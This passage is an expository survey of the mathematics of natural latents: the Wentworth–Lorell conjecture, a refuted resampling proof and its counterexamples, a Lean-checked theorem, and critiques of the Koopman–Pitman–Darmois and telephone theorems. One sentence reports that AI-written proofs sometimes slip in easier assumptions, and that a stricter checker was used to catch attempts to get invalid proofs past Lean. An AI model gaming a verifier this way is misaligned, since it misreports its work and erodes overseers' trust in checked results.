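Alice's guarantee requires a latent that each observable alone nearly determines. Many useful hidden variables, such as the bias of a coin or the temperature of a gas, are noisier because no finite amount of data determines them exactly. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. The proof they published that August failed, and Lorell's computer-checked proof followed a year later.

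### The conjecture and its exact case

Suppose a latent Λ satisfies the stochastic conditions to within ε, so that I(X₁;X₂|Λ), I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) are all at most ε. According to the conjecture, some latent Γ satisfies the deterministic conditions to within a constant multiple of ε:

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) ≤ Cε, H(Γ|X₁) ≤ Cε, H(Γ|X₂) ≤ Cε.

The constant C must not depend on the number of values, and the bound must hold for large errors as well as small ones. Wentworth and Lorell hoped for a C of about 2 or 3.

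Γ can't always be Λ itself, because Λ may contain unrelated noise, like the coin flip attached to a species label. A proof has to remove such noise without losing the information that makes X₁ and X₂ independent.

When the stochastic conditions hold exactly, the Gács–Körner common part W does this:

1. By the double Markov property, Λ depends on X₁ and X₂ only through W.
2. X₁ and X₂ each determine W, and they are independent given Λ. Two independent variables can both determine a third only if it is constant, so Λ determines W.
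3. Given W, any further detail in Λ is noise unrelated to the observables. X₁ and X₂ are therefore independent given W, just as they are given Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell picture W as the label of a block in the table of joint probabilities. A little noise joins the blocks into one, which makes W constant. One could try rounding Λ instead. For Carol's coin, replacing the noisy version of the bias with equal bins roughly doubles the total error, from about 0.62 bits to about 1.25. The hard part is showing that some deterministic latent keeps the increase in error within a bounded factor for every distribution, including those where Λ has no natural order to round along.

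### The August 2025 proof

The proof starts by resampling the latent. In one reader's example, the temperature Λ affects both whether a person has goose pimples (X₁) and whether a mirror is foggy (X₂). Resampling Λ from X₂ replaces the original temperature with one drawn from the distribution of temperatures given the mirror's state. The new latent Λ′ depends on the goose pimples only through the mirror, so I(Λ′;X₁|X₂) is exactly zero.

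Intuitively, the other redundancy error should stay small, because the mirror alone already gives nearly all the available information about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, set out to prove that if both redundancy errors are at most ε and all probabilities are positive, then I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) ≤ 9ε. The argument has three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a blank, except with probability p. This multiplies every error by p. If the bound fails anywhere, it therefore also fails for arbitrarily small errors, and it is enough to prove it there.
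2. For small errors, approximate each KL divergence, in natural units, by 2Σ(√P − √Q)². This is twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of square roots of probabilities.
3. Move from P(Λ|X₂) to P(Λ|X₁,X₂), then to P(Λ|X₁), then to P(Λ′|X₁). Each move covers an average distance of at most √(ε/2), so the whole path covers at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring and doubling gives 9ε.

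The second half of the proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* turns the resampled latent Λ′ into a deterministic one. It takes a latent whose three errors are each no larger than those of Λ′, chosen so that no other latent lowers one error without raising another. This optimal latent also depends on X₁ only through X₂, because Λ′ had no error on that condition.

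Suppose two values λ and λ′ of the optimal latent can both occur with the same value of X₂. Setting the derivative of a weighted sum of the errors to zero shows that the ratio P(x₁|λ)/P(x₁|λ′) is the same for every x₁. Both distributions sum to 1, so the ratio is 1, and the distribution of X₁ is the same given λ as given λ′.

Merging such values does no harm. Since the latent depends on X₁ only through X₂, the chain rule gives

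I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;Λ),

and merging values that predict the same X₁ leaves I(X₁;Λ) unchanged. Merging can't raise the redundancy errors either, because it only discards information. Once all such values have been merged, each value of X₂ goes with exactly one value of the latent, so X₂ determines it. The uncertainty that X₁ leaves about the latent then equals its stochastic redundancy error, I(Λ;X₂|X₁), and the latent is deterministic at no further cost.

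In the temperature example, the result would be roughly two categories of temperature, those at which the mirror fogs and those at which it doesn't. The proof shows that an optimal latent exists but doesn't give a general way to find it.

### The error in the resampling step

In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in the proof while trying to improve its constant. Gillen explains in a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that the approximation in the second step requires P/Q to be close to 1, but the first step shrinks P and Q by the same factor and so leaves their ratio unchanged.

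For example, suppose P gives an outcome probability 0.5 and Q gives it 0.005. Replacing the outcome with a blank all but one time in a million makes the difference between the two probabilities tiny, but P's is still 100 times Q's. The true divergence stays at about 2.2 times the approximation, however rare the outcome becomes. If P's probability is a million times Q's, the divergence is about 6.4 times the approximation, and this factor grows without limit as the ratio between the probabilities grows.

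The 9ε bound itself is false, as well as the step in its proof. Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample in which the resampled error is more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it into a family of examples for which no constant multiple of ε bounds the resampled error. In this family, the observables take the values A and B, the latent is 0 or 1, r is a large fixed number, and c is very small.

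| X₁ | X₂ | Probability with Λ = 0 | Probability with Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | A | 10rc | 10c |
| B | B | the rest, about 1/2 | c |
| A | B | c | c |

As c shrinks, the errors come almost entirely from cases where Λ = 1 occurs although one observable alone makes it look nearly impossible. Each such case contributes its probability times about log₂(1/c) bits:

- X₁ = A, X₂ = B and Λ = 1 has probability c. Someone who sees only that X₂ is B expects Λ = 1 with probability about 4c, so this case adds about c log₂(1/c) to I(Λ;X₁|X₂).
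- X₁ = B, X₂ = A and Λ = 1 has probability 10c. Someone who sees only that X₁ is B also finds Λ = 1 nearly impossible, so this case adds about 10c log₂(1/c) to I(Λ;X₂|X₁).

The two original errors therefore add up to about 11c log₂(1/c). When X₁ is B and X₂ is A, Λ is 1 in only one of every r + 1 cases. But when X₂ is A, X₁ is usually A too, and then Λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Resampling from X₂ therefore sets Λ′ to 1 about half the time, even when X₁ is B. The unexpected combination now has probability 5(r + 1)c, and the error I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) is about 5(r + 1)c log₂(1/c).

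As c goes to zero, the ratio of the resampled error to the sum of the original errors approaches 5(r + 1)/11. This limit is 10 for r = 21 and 1,000 for r = 2,199, and it grows without bound as r increases, so no constant can replace the 9.

This family refutes the resampling step but not the conjecture, because Λ is not a natural latent. It mediates badly, leaving about 0.69 bits of dependence between X₁ and X₂. But adding mediation as a premise doesn't restore the expected bound. In another of Gillen and Harwood's examples, the resampled error is 3.39 times the sum of all three original errors, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's numerical tests had suggested a factor of about 1.

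Those tests had also suggested that the resampled error was never more than about four times the sum of the redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar counterexamples, with almost all the probability on one outcome, but took them for rounding errors. Gillen thought the same at first and spent a day looking for a bug. They were convinced the counterexamples were real only after repeating the calculation with software that keeps as many digits as needed.

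### Two results that survived

Wentworth and Lorell soon found a related inequality that does hold, which they call chainability. Let P be the original joint distribution of the observables and the latent. Let Q be the distribution after resampling the latent from X₁, S the distribution after resampling it from X₂, and T the distribution after resampling it from X₂ and then from X₁. Then

D(P||T) ≤ D(P||Q) + D(P||S).

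The two terms on the right are the original redundancy errors, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). The proof is short:

1. Q and T both draw the latent using X₁ alone, and Q gives the latent and X₁ the same joint distribution as P does. This splits the divergence exactly: D(P||T) = D(P||Q) + D(Q||T).
2. Q and T differ only in the joint distribution of X₁ and the latent. For Q, this is the distribution under P, and for T it is the distribution under S. Ignoring X₂ cannot increase a divergence, so D(Q||T) ≤ D(P||S).

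The distribution T produced by two rounds of resampling is therefore still a good description of the original distribution P, and the bound on D(P||T) has a constant of 1 and no dependence on dimension. But the failed proof required a bound on D(S||T), the redundancy error of the resampled latent, which weights each case by its probability after resampling rather than under P. In the counterexample, resampling makes the unexpected combination about r/2 times as common, so the bound on D(P||T) does not usefully limit D(S||T).

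Lorell found numerical counterexamples showing that chainability doesn't extend to all graphs. Wentworth and Lorell also considered measuring errors only by their effect on predictions about the observables. A reader pointed out that the redundancy conditions would then be trivial, because resampling the latent never changes the distribution of X₁ and X₂.

A second repair changes the measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions U and V compares each of them with their average, M = (U + V)/2:

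JS(U,V) = ½D(U||M) + ½D(V||M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between U and V equals the information that one sample gives about whether it came from U or V, when each is equally likely, so it never exceeds one bit. Its square root satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, uses this to prove that resampling preserves all three conditions.

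Let ε₂ be the Jensen–Shannon error of the condition that Λ depends on the observables only through X₂, ε₁ the error of the same condition for X₁, and ε_m the mediation error. Resampling from X₂ reduces the first error to zero. The new values of the other two are at most

(2√ε₂ + √ε₁)² and (2√ε₂ + √ε_m)².

For redundancy, the proof goes from S to P, from P to Q and from Q to T, and adds the distances, which are √ε₂, √ε₁ and at most √ε₂. For mediation, it goes through P to the distribution in which Λ makes X₁ and X₂ independent. If all three original errors equal ε, the distances in each case add up to at most 3√ε. Squaring this gives a bound of 9ε, the same multiple that the earlier proof claimed for KL divergence. In general, every new error is at most five times the sum of the old ones.

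The counterexample doesn't affect this version. Because the divergence never exceeds one bit, an event with probability of order c adds at most order c to the error, without the factor log₂(1/c). The mismatch when X₁ is B and X₂ is A then already counts as a large error before resampling.

Lorell was unsure whether to use the new measure throughout the theory. One commenter argued for keeping KL divergence, which measures how much worse compression or prediction gets when it uses the wrong distribution, because that loss is a reason to expect different minds to settle on the same concepts. A practical objection is that the deterministic conditions are entropies, and converting a Jensen–Shannon error to bits can reintroduce the logarithm of the number of values, because the error is bounded in the same way as an error rate.

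### A search for counterexamples

Gillen and Harwood spent the following months trying to prove or refute the conjecture. In January 2026 they reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that the best deterministic latent they could find never had a total error more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic latent.

A constant or a copy of one observable can always serve as a deterministic latent. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is the uncertainty about X₁ that remains once X₂ is known. A constant is better when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy is better when they nearly determine each other.

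For the noisy bit pair, the best deterministic latent is always either the constant, with an error of 1 − h(q), or the copy, with an error of h(q). The best stochastic latent that Harwood and Gillen found is a noisy bit. When X₁ and X₂ agree, it usually equals their common value, and when they disagree, it is a fair coin flip. Optimising this latent gives the following totals.

| Flip probability q | Best stochastic total (bits) | Best deterministic total (bits) | Ratio |
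|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.081 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.198 | 0.286 | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | 0.275 | 0.500 | 1.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.252 | 0.278 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

The worst case is at q ≈ 0.11, where the constant and the copy are equally bad. When the bits agree, the noisy latent there equals their common value about 95% of the time. It leaves 0.07 bits of dependence between them, and each redundancy error is about 0.10 bits. For q ≥ 0.25, no noisy latent of this form improves on a constant.

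Harwood and Gillen came close to a full proof for this family. They found a formula for the noisy latent, which involves a root of a sixth-degree polynomial, and showed that every small change to the latent increases the total error. They did not rule out a better latent of a completely different kind. Making one value of each bit more likely than the other did not produce a worse ratio.

For pairs of three-valued variables, one optimiser chose the joint distribution and a second searched for the best latents for it. The worst ratios clustered around 1.79. A few runs gave larger values, but in those the second optimiser had not found the best latent.

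The search only covered variables with up to three values, because the number of such false optima grows quickly with the number of values, but the conjecture covers variables of any size. The search also missed some bad cases within that range. A three-valued variable can imitate a two-valued one by never using its third value, so the true worst ratio for three-valued variables is at least 1.82, but the search found only 1.79. The earlier tests of resampling had also missed bad cases, since they found a maximum factor of about 4 when the factor has no maximum.

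Harwood and Gillen also tried to prove the pattern. A constant or a copy would always be good enough if the stochastic total were always at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). A commenter gave a counterexample. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact deterministic natural latent, so the stochastic total is zero, but all three quantities equal k bits.

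In another attempt, they treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's redundancy errors are at most the average of its components' errors. The proof also needs a bound on how far below that average the mixture's errors can fall, but the bounds they derived became useless as the weight of one component went to zero.

### A computer-checked theorem

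Lorell settled the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem concerns total errors. For any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the two such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)].

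The original proof has C = 1771 for all distributions and any number of values. If each stochastic error is at most ε, each deterministic error is therefore at most 3Cε.

Lorell gave no proof in ordinary prose and had not closely studied how the Lean proof works. Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from its definitions, but a person still has to check that those definitions express the intended conjecture. This check matters because AI-written proofs sometimes add assumptions that make the task easier. One reader had already written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand. With a small amount of connecting code, Lorell's proof also established that version, and it passed a stricter checker designed to catch attempts to get an invalid proof past Lean.

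In the discussion that followed, contributors reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, again with computer-checked proofs. Another contributor showed that C must be at least 1.948, so Harwood and Gillen's search did not find the worst possible ratio. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2.

| Constant C | Total stochastic error that guarantees a deterministic total of 0.01 bits |
|---|---|
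| 1771 | 0.0000056 bits |
| 698 | 0.000014 bits |
| 96 | 0.00010 bits |
| 2, if provable | 0.005 bits |

Even at C = 96, the theorem is too weak for many applications. For Carol's coin, it guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 60 bits, while equal bins achieve about 1.25 bits. The theorem is important because its bound is linear in the errors and doesn't depend on how many values the variables have, so it is useful for variables of any size if the errors are small enough.

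Γ is approximately Λ with the irrelevant noise removed. Let s be the total stochastic error of Λ. The inequality for mediators and redunds bounds H(Γ|Λ) by (C + 1)s, so Λ nearly determines Γ. By the stochastic form of the same inequality, Λ gives at most (C + 1)s further bits about the observables once Γ is known.

Γ also depends only on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂, so Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions, can both compute it without comparing their latents. Alice's latent no longer has to be deterministic. If it has a total stochastic error of s and Bob's latent mediates exactly, then knowing Bob's latent leaves at most Cs bits of uncertainty about Γ.

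A contributor working with the language model GPT-5.6 extended the theorem to any finite number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The Lean proofs cover the case where each observable alone gives nearly all the information about the latent, the weaker case where all but one of them together do, and every case in between.

### Why the mediation error cannot stay fixed

A bound on the sum of the errors allows Γ to mediate much less well than Λ while being easier to determine from the observables. One contributor wanted a stricter theorem, in which Γ mediates at least as well as Λ and its redundancy errors are at most a constant times those of Λ. The language model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to it that uses only the noisy bit pair and an extra coin.

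Let X and Y be the noisy bit pair. The latent V reveals X with probability λ and is otherwise blank, and whether it is blank has nothing to do with X or Y. Its errors are

- I(X;Y|V) = (1 − λ)I(X;Y), because X and Y keep all their dependence when V is blank and none when V reveals X;
- I(V;X|Y) = λh(q), because someone who knows Y still lacks h(q) bits about X, which V provides with probability λ;
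- I(V;Y|X) = 0.

Let Γ be any function of X and Y that mediates at least as well as V. It can't be constant, because conditioning on a constant leaves all of I(X;Y). The four combinations of X and Y can be placed in a ring, in the order 00, 01, 11, 10, so that neighbours share the value of either X or Y. If Γ differs between two neighbours, knowing only their shared value leaves Γ uncertain, which adds h(q)/2 to the total redundancy error. A non-constant Γ must change at least twice around the ring, so the total is at least h(q), which a copy of X achieves.

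The best deterministic latent therefore has a redundancy error of h(q), compared with λh(q) for V. The ratio is 1/λ, or 1,000 when V reveals X one time in a thousand. Since λ can be as small as we like, no constant bounds this ratio, even though X and Y have only two values each.

This happens because stochastic latents can mix two strategies in any proportion. If an independent coin chooses between two latents and the result records which one it chose, each error is the weighted average of the two latents' errors. The points that stochastic latents can reach on a graph of mediation error against redundancy error therefore form a convex region. V lies on the line between the constant, at (I(X;Y), 0), and the copy of X, at (0, h(q)). A deterministic latent can't include the coin, because X and Y don't determine how it landed. For a fixed pair of variables, functions of X and Y reach only finitely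 many points. A deterministic latent that must mediate slightly better than the constant therefore has to jump to the next point and take on its full redundancy error, while V can move a short way along the line and add only a little.

This kind of mixing can't produce a counterexample to Lorell's theorem, because the total error of V is a weighted average of the totals for the constant variable and the copy, so it is at least as large as the smaller of the two. The same holds if mediation and redundancy have different weights in the sum. A possible stronger theorem would therefore use one constant for all weights. Lorell's theorem already covers each choice of weights, but its constant grows as they become more unequal.

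In this example, the stricter version also fails only if Γ's mediation error may not exceed V's at all. If it may exceed V's by some fixed η > 0, the constant is allowed whenever λI(X;Y) is at most η, and for larger λ the ratio is less than I(X;Y)/η. With q = 0.01 and η = 0.01 bits, the ratio never exceeds 92. If Γ's mediation error may instead be up to twice V's, the constant is allowed for every λ up to one half, and the ratio stays below 2. This example does not show whether such relaxed versions hold for all distributions.

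Hiding the coin, by contrast, lowers the total error. The best noisy latent at q = 0.11 copies X or Y at random, without recording which, and then flips the result about 5% of the time. Its total error is 0.275 bits, compared with 0.5 for a constant latent or an exact copy of X or Y, because an observer who sees only the final bit can't separate the components. Recording the choices would bring the average back to 0.5. The revealed coin already rules out the version with fixed mediation error. Because the hidden coin lowers the total, even the bound on the sum needs a constant larger than 1.

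## Fixed-size summaries and information that survives at a distance

Before natural latents, Wentworth tried to build a theory of natural abstractions on two exact theorems. A natural abstraction is a summary of a complicated system that many minds would settle on, such as the temperature of a gas. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem identifies the families of distributions that allow a summary of fixed size, and the telephone theorem describes what information can persist over long distances. Both theorems are true, but the obvious approximate version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem is false, and the telephone theorem needs restating before it applies at any finite distance.

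### Exponential families

An exponential family is a set of distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ, of the form

p(x|θ) = h(x) exp(f₁(θ)g₁(x) + … + f_D(θ)g_D(x) − A(θ)),

where A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the densities of n independent samples adds their exponents, so the parameter interacts with the data only through D totals, such as g₁(x₁) + … + g₁(xₙ). These totals are a sufficient statistic, and there are D of them whether n is ten or a billion. For the Gaussian distribution, the exponent −(x − μ)²/2σ² expands into terms in x and x², so the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares contain everything the data say about the mean and variance.

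The Cauchy distribution looks like a Gaussian with much heavier tails. Its density is 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)), with centre θ. Averaging doesn't improve the estimate of θ, because the average of a million Cauchy measurements has the same distribution as a single one. No fixed-size summary is sufficient. Apart from a constant, the likelihood is one over the product of the factors 1 + (xₖ − θ)². That product is a polynomial in θ with roots xₖ ± √−1, so the likelihood function determines all n measurements, though not their order. A sufficient statistic always determines the likelihood up to a constant factor, so it must also determine the measurements up to order.

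Koopman, Pitman and Darmois independently proved in the 1930s that the Cauchy family is typical in lacking a fixed-size sufficient statistic. If the samples are independent and identically distributed, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose dimension stays bounded as the data grow (*KPD is a weak obstruction*). One regularity condition is that the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. The standard exception, given in a comment on Wentworth's post *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, is data uniform between 0 and θ, where the largest observation is sufficient although the family is not exponential. Another reader notes that a single real number can encode a whole list of real numbers, for instance by interleaving their digits. A bound on the dimension therefore restricts nothing unless the statistic is reasonably smooth. *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman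 Theorem* (Jeffreys, 1960) extends the result to discrete parameters and data.

The theorem seems to leave most of statistics without useful summaries. *Sufficient statistic paradox* (Cook, 2020) reports that the statistician Persi Diaconis called this a paradox because modern statistics uses far richer classes of distributions than exponential families.

### Wentworth's generalisation

In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth drops the assumption that the samples are independent and identically distributed. Suppose n continuous variables form a Bayesian network given θ, and a D-dimensional statistic is sufficient for θ. If each variable has at most k parents, children and other parents of its children in total, then fewer than k²D of the variables can lack the exponential form. Wentworth gives k = 6 for a circuit of simple logic gates. With that k, if a million variables had a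 ten-dimensional sufficient statistic, fewer than 360 of them could be exceptions.

If the variables are independent given θ, there are at most D exceptions, and the proof is short:

1. Compare every θ with a fixed reference value θ₀. The log-likelihood ratio, as a function of θ, is a sum of n functions, one for each variable.
2. The summary determines this sum, so small changes in the data can move it in at most D independent directions.
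3. Choose a set of at most D variables whose changes, at some point, cover as many directions as possible. Hold these variables fixed there. Changing any other variable can then move the sum only along the same directions.
4. The contribution of each remaining variable is therefore a combination of the same D functions of θ, which is the exponential form. The chosen variables are the possible exceptions.

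If the variables are also identically distributed, swapping an exception with an ordinary variable shows that the exception has the exponential form too. This only requires D to be smaller than n.

Wentworth wanted the result because exponential families are easy to represent. A program could store a few feature functions and their weights instead of a whole distribution. Wentworth also described the proof methods as "smooth" and expected that systems with approximately sufficient summaries would be approximately exponential, apart from a few variables.

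### Why the approximate version fails

The Cauchy family is a counterexample. Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. For large n, its typical error is √(2/n). Suppose someone keeps θ̂ and throws away the data. They can create replacement data by drawing n new Cauchy measurements and shifting them all by the same amount, so that the maximum likelihood estimate from the new measurements equals θ̂.

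The artificial data differ from the real data only because the pattern of gaps between the real measurements indicates how accurate θ̂ is likely to be. Expanding the log-likelihood around its peak shows that the gaps and the error in θ̂ share about 0.9/n bits of information. For n = 1,000 that is 0.0009 bits, so by Pinsker's inequality the artificial data are within about 0.018 of the real data in total variation, whatever the value of θ. θ̂ alone is therefore very nearly sufficient, although exact sufficiency requires all 1,000 measurements.

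Le Cam's asymptotic theory gives a similar result for smooth families in general. Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, state the condition, called local asymptotic sufficiency, using artificial data generated from θ̂ as if a fixed value θ₀ were the true parameter. If the true parameter is θ₀ + c/√n, for any fixed c, the total variation distance between the distributions of the artificial and real data tends to zero as n grows. The condition is local because c/√n shrinks at the same rate as the error of the estimate, and it holds under weak smoothness assumptions.

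The Cauchy family itself gets no closer to exponential form as n grows. In a family with one term in the exponent, the evidence for θ = 5 over θ = 0 would be a linear function of the evidence for θ = −5 over θ = 0. It is for a Gaussian with known variance. For a single Cauchy measurement, the values in bits are:

| Measurement x | Evidence for θ = 5 over θ = 0 | Evidence for θ = −5 over θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
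| −5 | −2.0 | 4.7 |
| 0 | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| 5 | 4.7 | −2.0 |

No straight line passes near all three points, and collecting more measurements doesn't change them.

The exact proof fails because it requires the summary to determine the likelihood for every possible data set. If half the measurements were near −5 and half near 5, the likelihood would have two peaks, which θ̂ alone can't describe. A sample of 1,000 Cauchy measurements almost never looks like that, so such cases barely affect an average error. The intersection property failed for the noisy copies of one bit for the same reason.

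A weaker, local version does hold. Within a few multiples of 1/√n of the true parameter, the log-likelihood of a large sample is close to a parabola, as it would be for a Gaussian with unknown mean. But this is true of almost every smooth family, so a small summary that is approximately sufficient is no evidence that single measurements come from an exponential family.

Even exact summaries of fixed size don't always imply an exponential family. *KPD is a weak obstruction* constructs models of dependent data that have such summaries and can have the heavy tails of a power law. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) replaces the ordinary likelihood with versions that statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers. Under these versions, the families with a fixed number of sufficient statistics are power-law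 families.

### Half the memory

Hayashi and Tan also measured how much memory an approximately sufficient statistic needs. For n flips of a coin, the number of heads is exactly sufficient and has n + 1 possible values, so storing it takes about log₂ n bits. Most of that precision is unnecessary, because the count for a fair coin typically varies by about √n/2 from one run to the next.

In a million flips of a fair coin, the number of heads typically varies by about 500. Storing the exact count takes 19.9 bits, while storing it to the nearest hundred takes 13.3. To generate artificial data from the rounded count, one picks a count at random from those that round to it, then a random sequence with that many heads. The distribution of the artificial data is within about 0.02 of the real one in total variation. With a hundred times as many flips, the exact count takes another 6.6 bits, but a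 count rounded to the nearest thousand takes only 3.3 more than the earlier rounded count and gives an equally accurate distribution.

When each of n observations has d + 1 possible values with unknown probabilities, the exact counts take about d log₂ n bits. Hayashi and Tan prove that an approximately sufficient statistic needs only about (d/2) log₂ n bits for the error to tend to zero as n grows. No method can use a smaller multiple of log₂ n, even if the error is allowed to be close to its maximum.

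The upper bound requires smoothness but not exponential form, so for a Cauchy family with θ in a bounded range, about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant can replace n real numbers. This removes much of Diaconis's paradox, because large samples from rich families have small summaries if approximate ones are allowed.

### The telephone theorem

In *Information at a Distance Is Mediated by Deterministic Constraints*, Wentworth argues that information passed along a Markov chain is, in the long run, either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Wentworth models physics as a game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line and little of it reaches the end. A toaster affects a distant thermometer only through the layers of air between them, so the layers form a Markov chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, where M₀ is the state of the toaster. In a sealed box of gas, the layers are successive snapshots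 of the molecules, and the information that survives is the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

To state the theorem precisely, let fₙ be the probabilities that someone who sees only Mₙ would give to the possible values of M₀. These probabilities contain everything Mₙ reveals about M₀. According to the theorem, they settle down as n grows, so observers at two sufficiently distant layers almost always have nearly the same beliefs about M₀. The proof assumes that M₀ and M₁ share a finite amount of information:

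1. I(M₀;Mₙ) never increases along the chain and can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit.
2. By the chain rule, the information lost between layers n and n + k is I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊ₖ). Once n is large, this is as small as we like for every k.
3. Because the layers form a Markov chain, this loss is also the average KL divergence from fₙ to fₙ₊ₖ. By Pinsker's inequality, a small loss means that the two are close in total variation on average.

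For variables with finitely many values, *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves that two neighbouring layers contain exactly the same amount of information about M₀ if and only if fₙ = fₙ₊₁ with probability 1.

Information can also survive without any quantity being exactly equal from one layer to the next. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an old one, throws the old one away, and repeats this with each new string. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. The average length in layer n still estimates the original length, with an error whose standard deviation never exceeds σ. The averages of neighbouring layers are never exactly equal, but the difference between them shrinks, and is typically about 0.022σ between layers 10 and 11.

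### A bit that flips once in a thousand steps

Behavior in the limit can be very different from behavior at finite distances. Let M₀ be a fair coin, and suppose each step flips the bit with probability 0.001. After n steps, the bit differs from M₀ with probability (1 − 0.998ⁿ)/2.

| Steps | Chance that the bit is wrong | Information left about M₀ (bits) | Lost in the next step (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
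| 1 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.0094 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.920 | 0.0064 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.561 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000 | 0.432 | 0.013 | 0.00005 |
| 2,000 | 0.491 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |

The first step loses 0.0114 bits, and no later step loses more. But any non-constant function of the bit changes whenever the bit flips, so nothing informative is exactly conserved. The theorem correctly gives a limit of zero for the information about M₀. An observer 100 steps away still has more than half a bit of it, and one 1,000 steps away has almost none.

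The proof does give a bound for finite distances. The losses along the chain add up to the total drop in information, which is at most H(M₀). So at most H(M₀)/δ steps can lose more than δ bits each, however long the chain is. If a one-bit message travels a million steps, at most 100 of them can lose more than 0.01 bits. At each of the remaining steps, the beliefs of neighbouring observers differ by at most 0.059 on average.

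This doesn't guarantee that the message survives, because many small losses can add up to a large one. For half of a one-bit message to survive N steps, the average loss per step must be at most 1/(2N) bits, or 0.0005 bits when N is 1,000. To meet that limit, the flipping chain would need a flip probability of about 0.00012, roughly an eighth of its actual value. So the farther the information has to travel, the more nearly the quantity has to be conserved. For some chains we can also calculate how quickly information fades with distance. In this one, the information left after n steps is at most 0.998²ⁿ bits, a bound that halves about every 173 steps.

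A similar counting argument works without a Markov chain. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, describe a version based on what Wentworth told them. It starts with many variables that together provide information about a target Y, and repeatedly removes the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. If Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, then at some stage the largest such loss is at most 0.01 bits. The remaining variables are then redundant about Y, in the sense that removing any one of them loses almost no information about it. But they may contain no information about Y at all. If ten variables each hold one bit of Y and the rest are noise, the procedure removes the ten useful variables first, and the redundant variables that remain are all noise.

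### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's change of approach

Chan, Lang and Jenner also wrote out formal proofs of both theorems and criticised what Wentworth had concluded from them. The telephone theorem does not show, as Wentworth had claimed, that distant parts of a large system interact only through a fairly low-dimensional summary. It also applies to a chain that copies a thousand-bit string perfectly forever, where the surviving summary is the whole string. They also warn that readers may take "deterministic constraints" to mean quantities that are eventually equal from layer to layer, a reading to which the strings are a counterexample.

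The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a small summary exists, but the telephone theorem doesn't provide one. Wentworth had hoped to use the telephone theorem to find the summary and the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem to show that the system was exponential given that summary. A separate proof was meant to connect exponential families to redundant information, but Wentworth told the critics that the proof was wrong and put the chance that its conclusion was false at 80%.

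They objected more broadly that the theorems concern infinite limits, while useful concepts apply at finite distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. They also pointed out that the results depend on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, but their centre of mass and separation may share none. Information theory also ignores how much computation is needed to use information, so two minds could hold the same information in forms that neither could translate into the other's.

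Wentworth fully accepted the objections about infinite limits and computation. The reply said that finite approximations were clearly the right direction and that the informal proofs had been written with a later finite version in mind. Wentworth later conceded that the finite case had been harder than expected. Wentworth disagreed with the objection about the choice of variables, arguing that physical interactions are local and so strongly favour some ways of dividing up the world over others.

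The finite version came with natural latents, whose theorems include an error term. In the flipping chain, any layer is an exact mediator between the layers on either side of it. If those layers are each 10 steps from the middle layer, each leaves 0.080 bits of uncertainty about the middle bit. This rises to 0.44 bits at 100 steps and 0.987 bits at 1,000 steps. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually with distance, instead of depending on whether any information survives forever.

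In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) now gives an approximate version of the telephone theorem, in which information that travels a non-trivial distance must be approximately conserved. Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold but is now looking for the next one. Open problems include how to represent high-level summaries and how to sample the details of a small region given its summary. Exponential families were meant to help with both.

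## Inferring causal structure from independences and from behaviour

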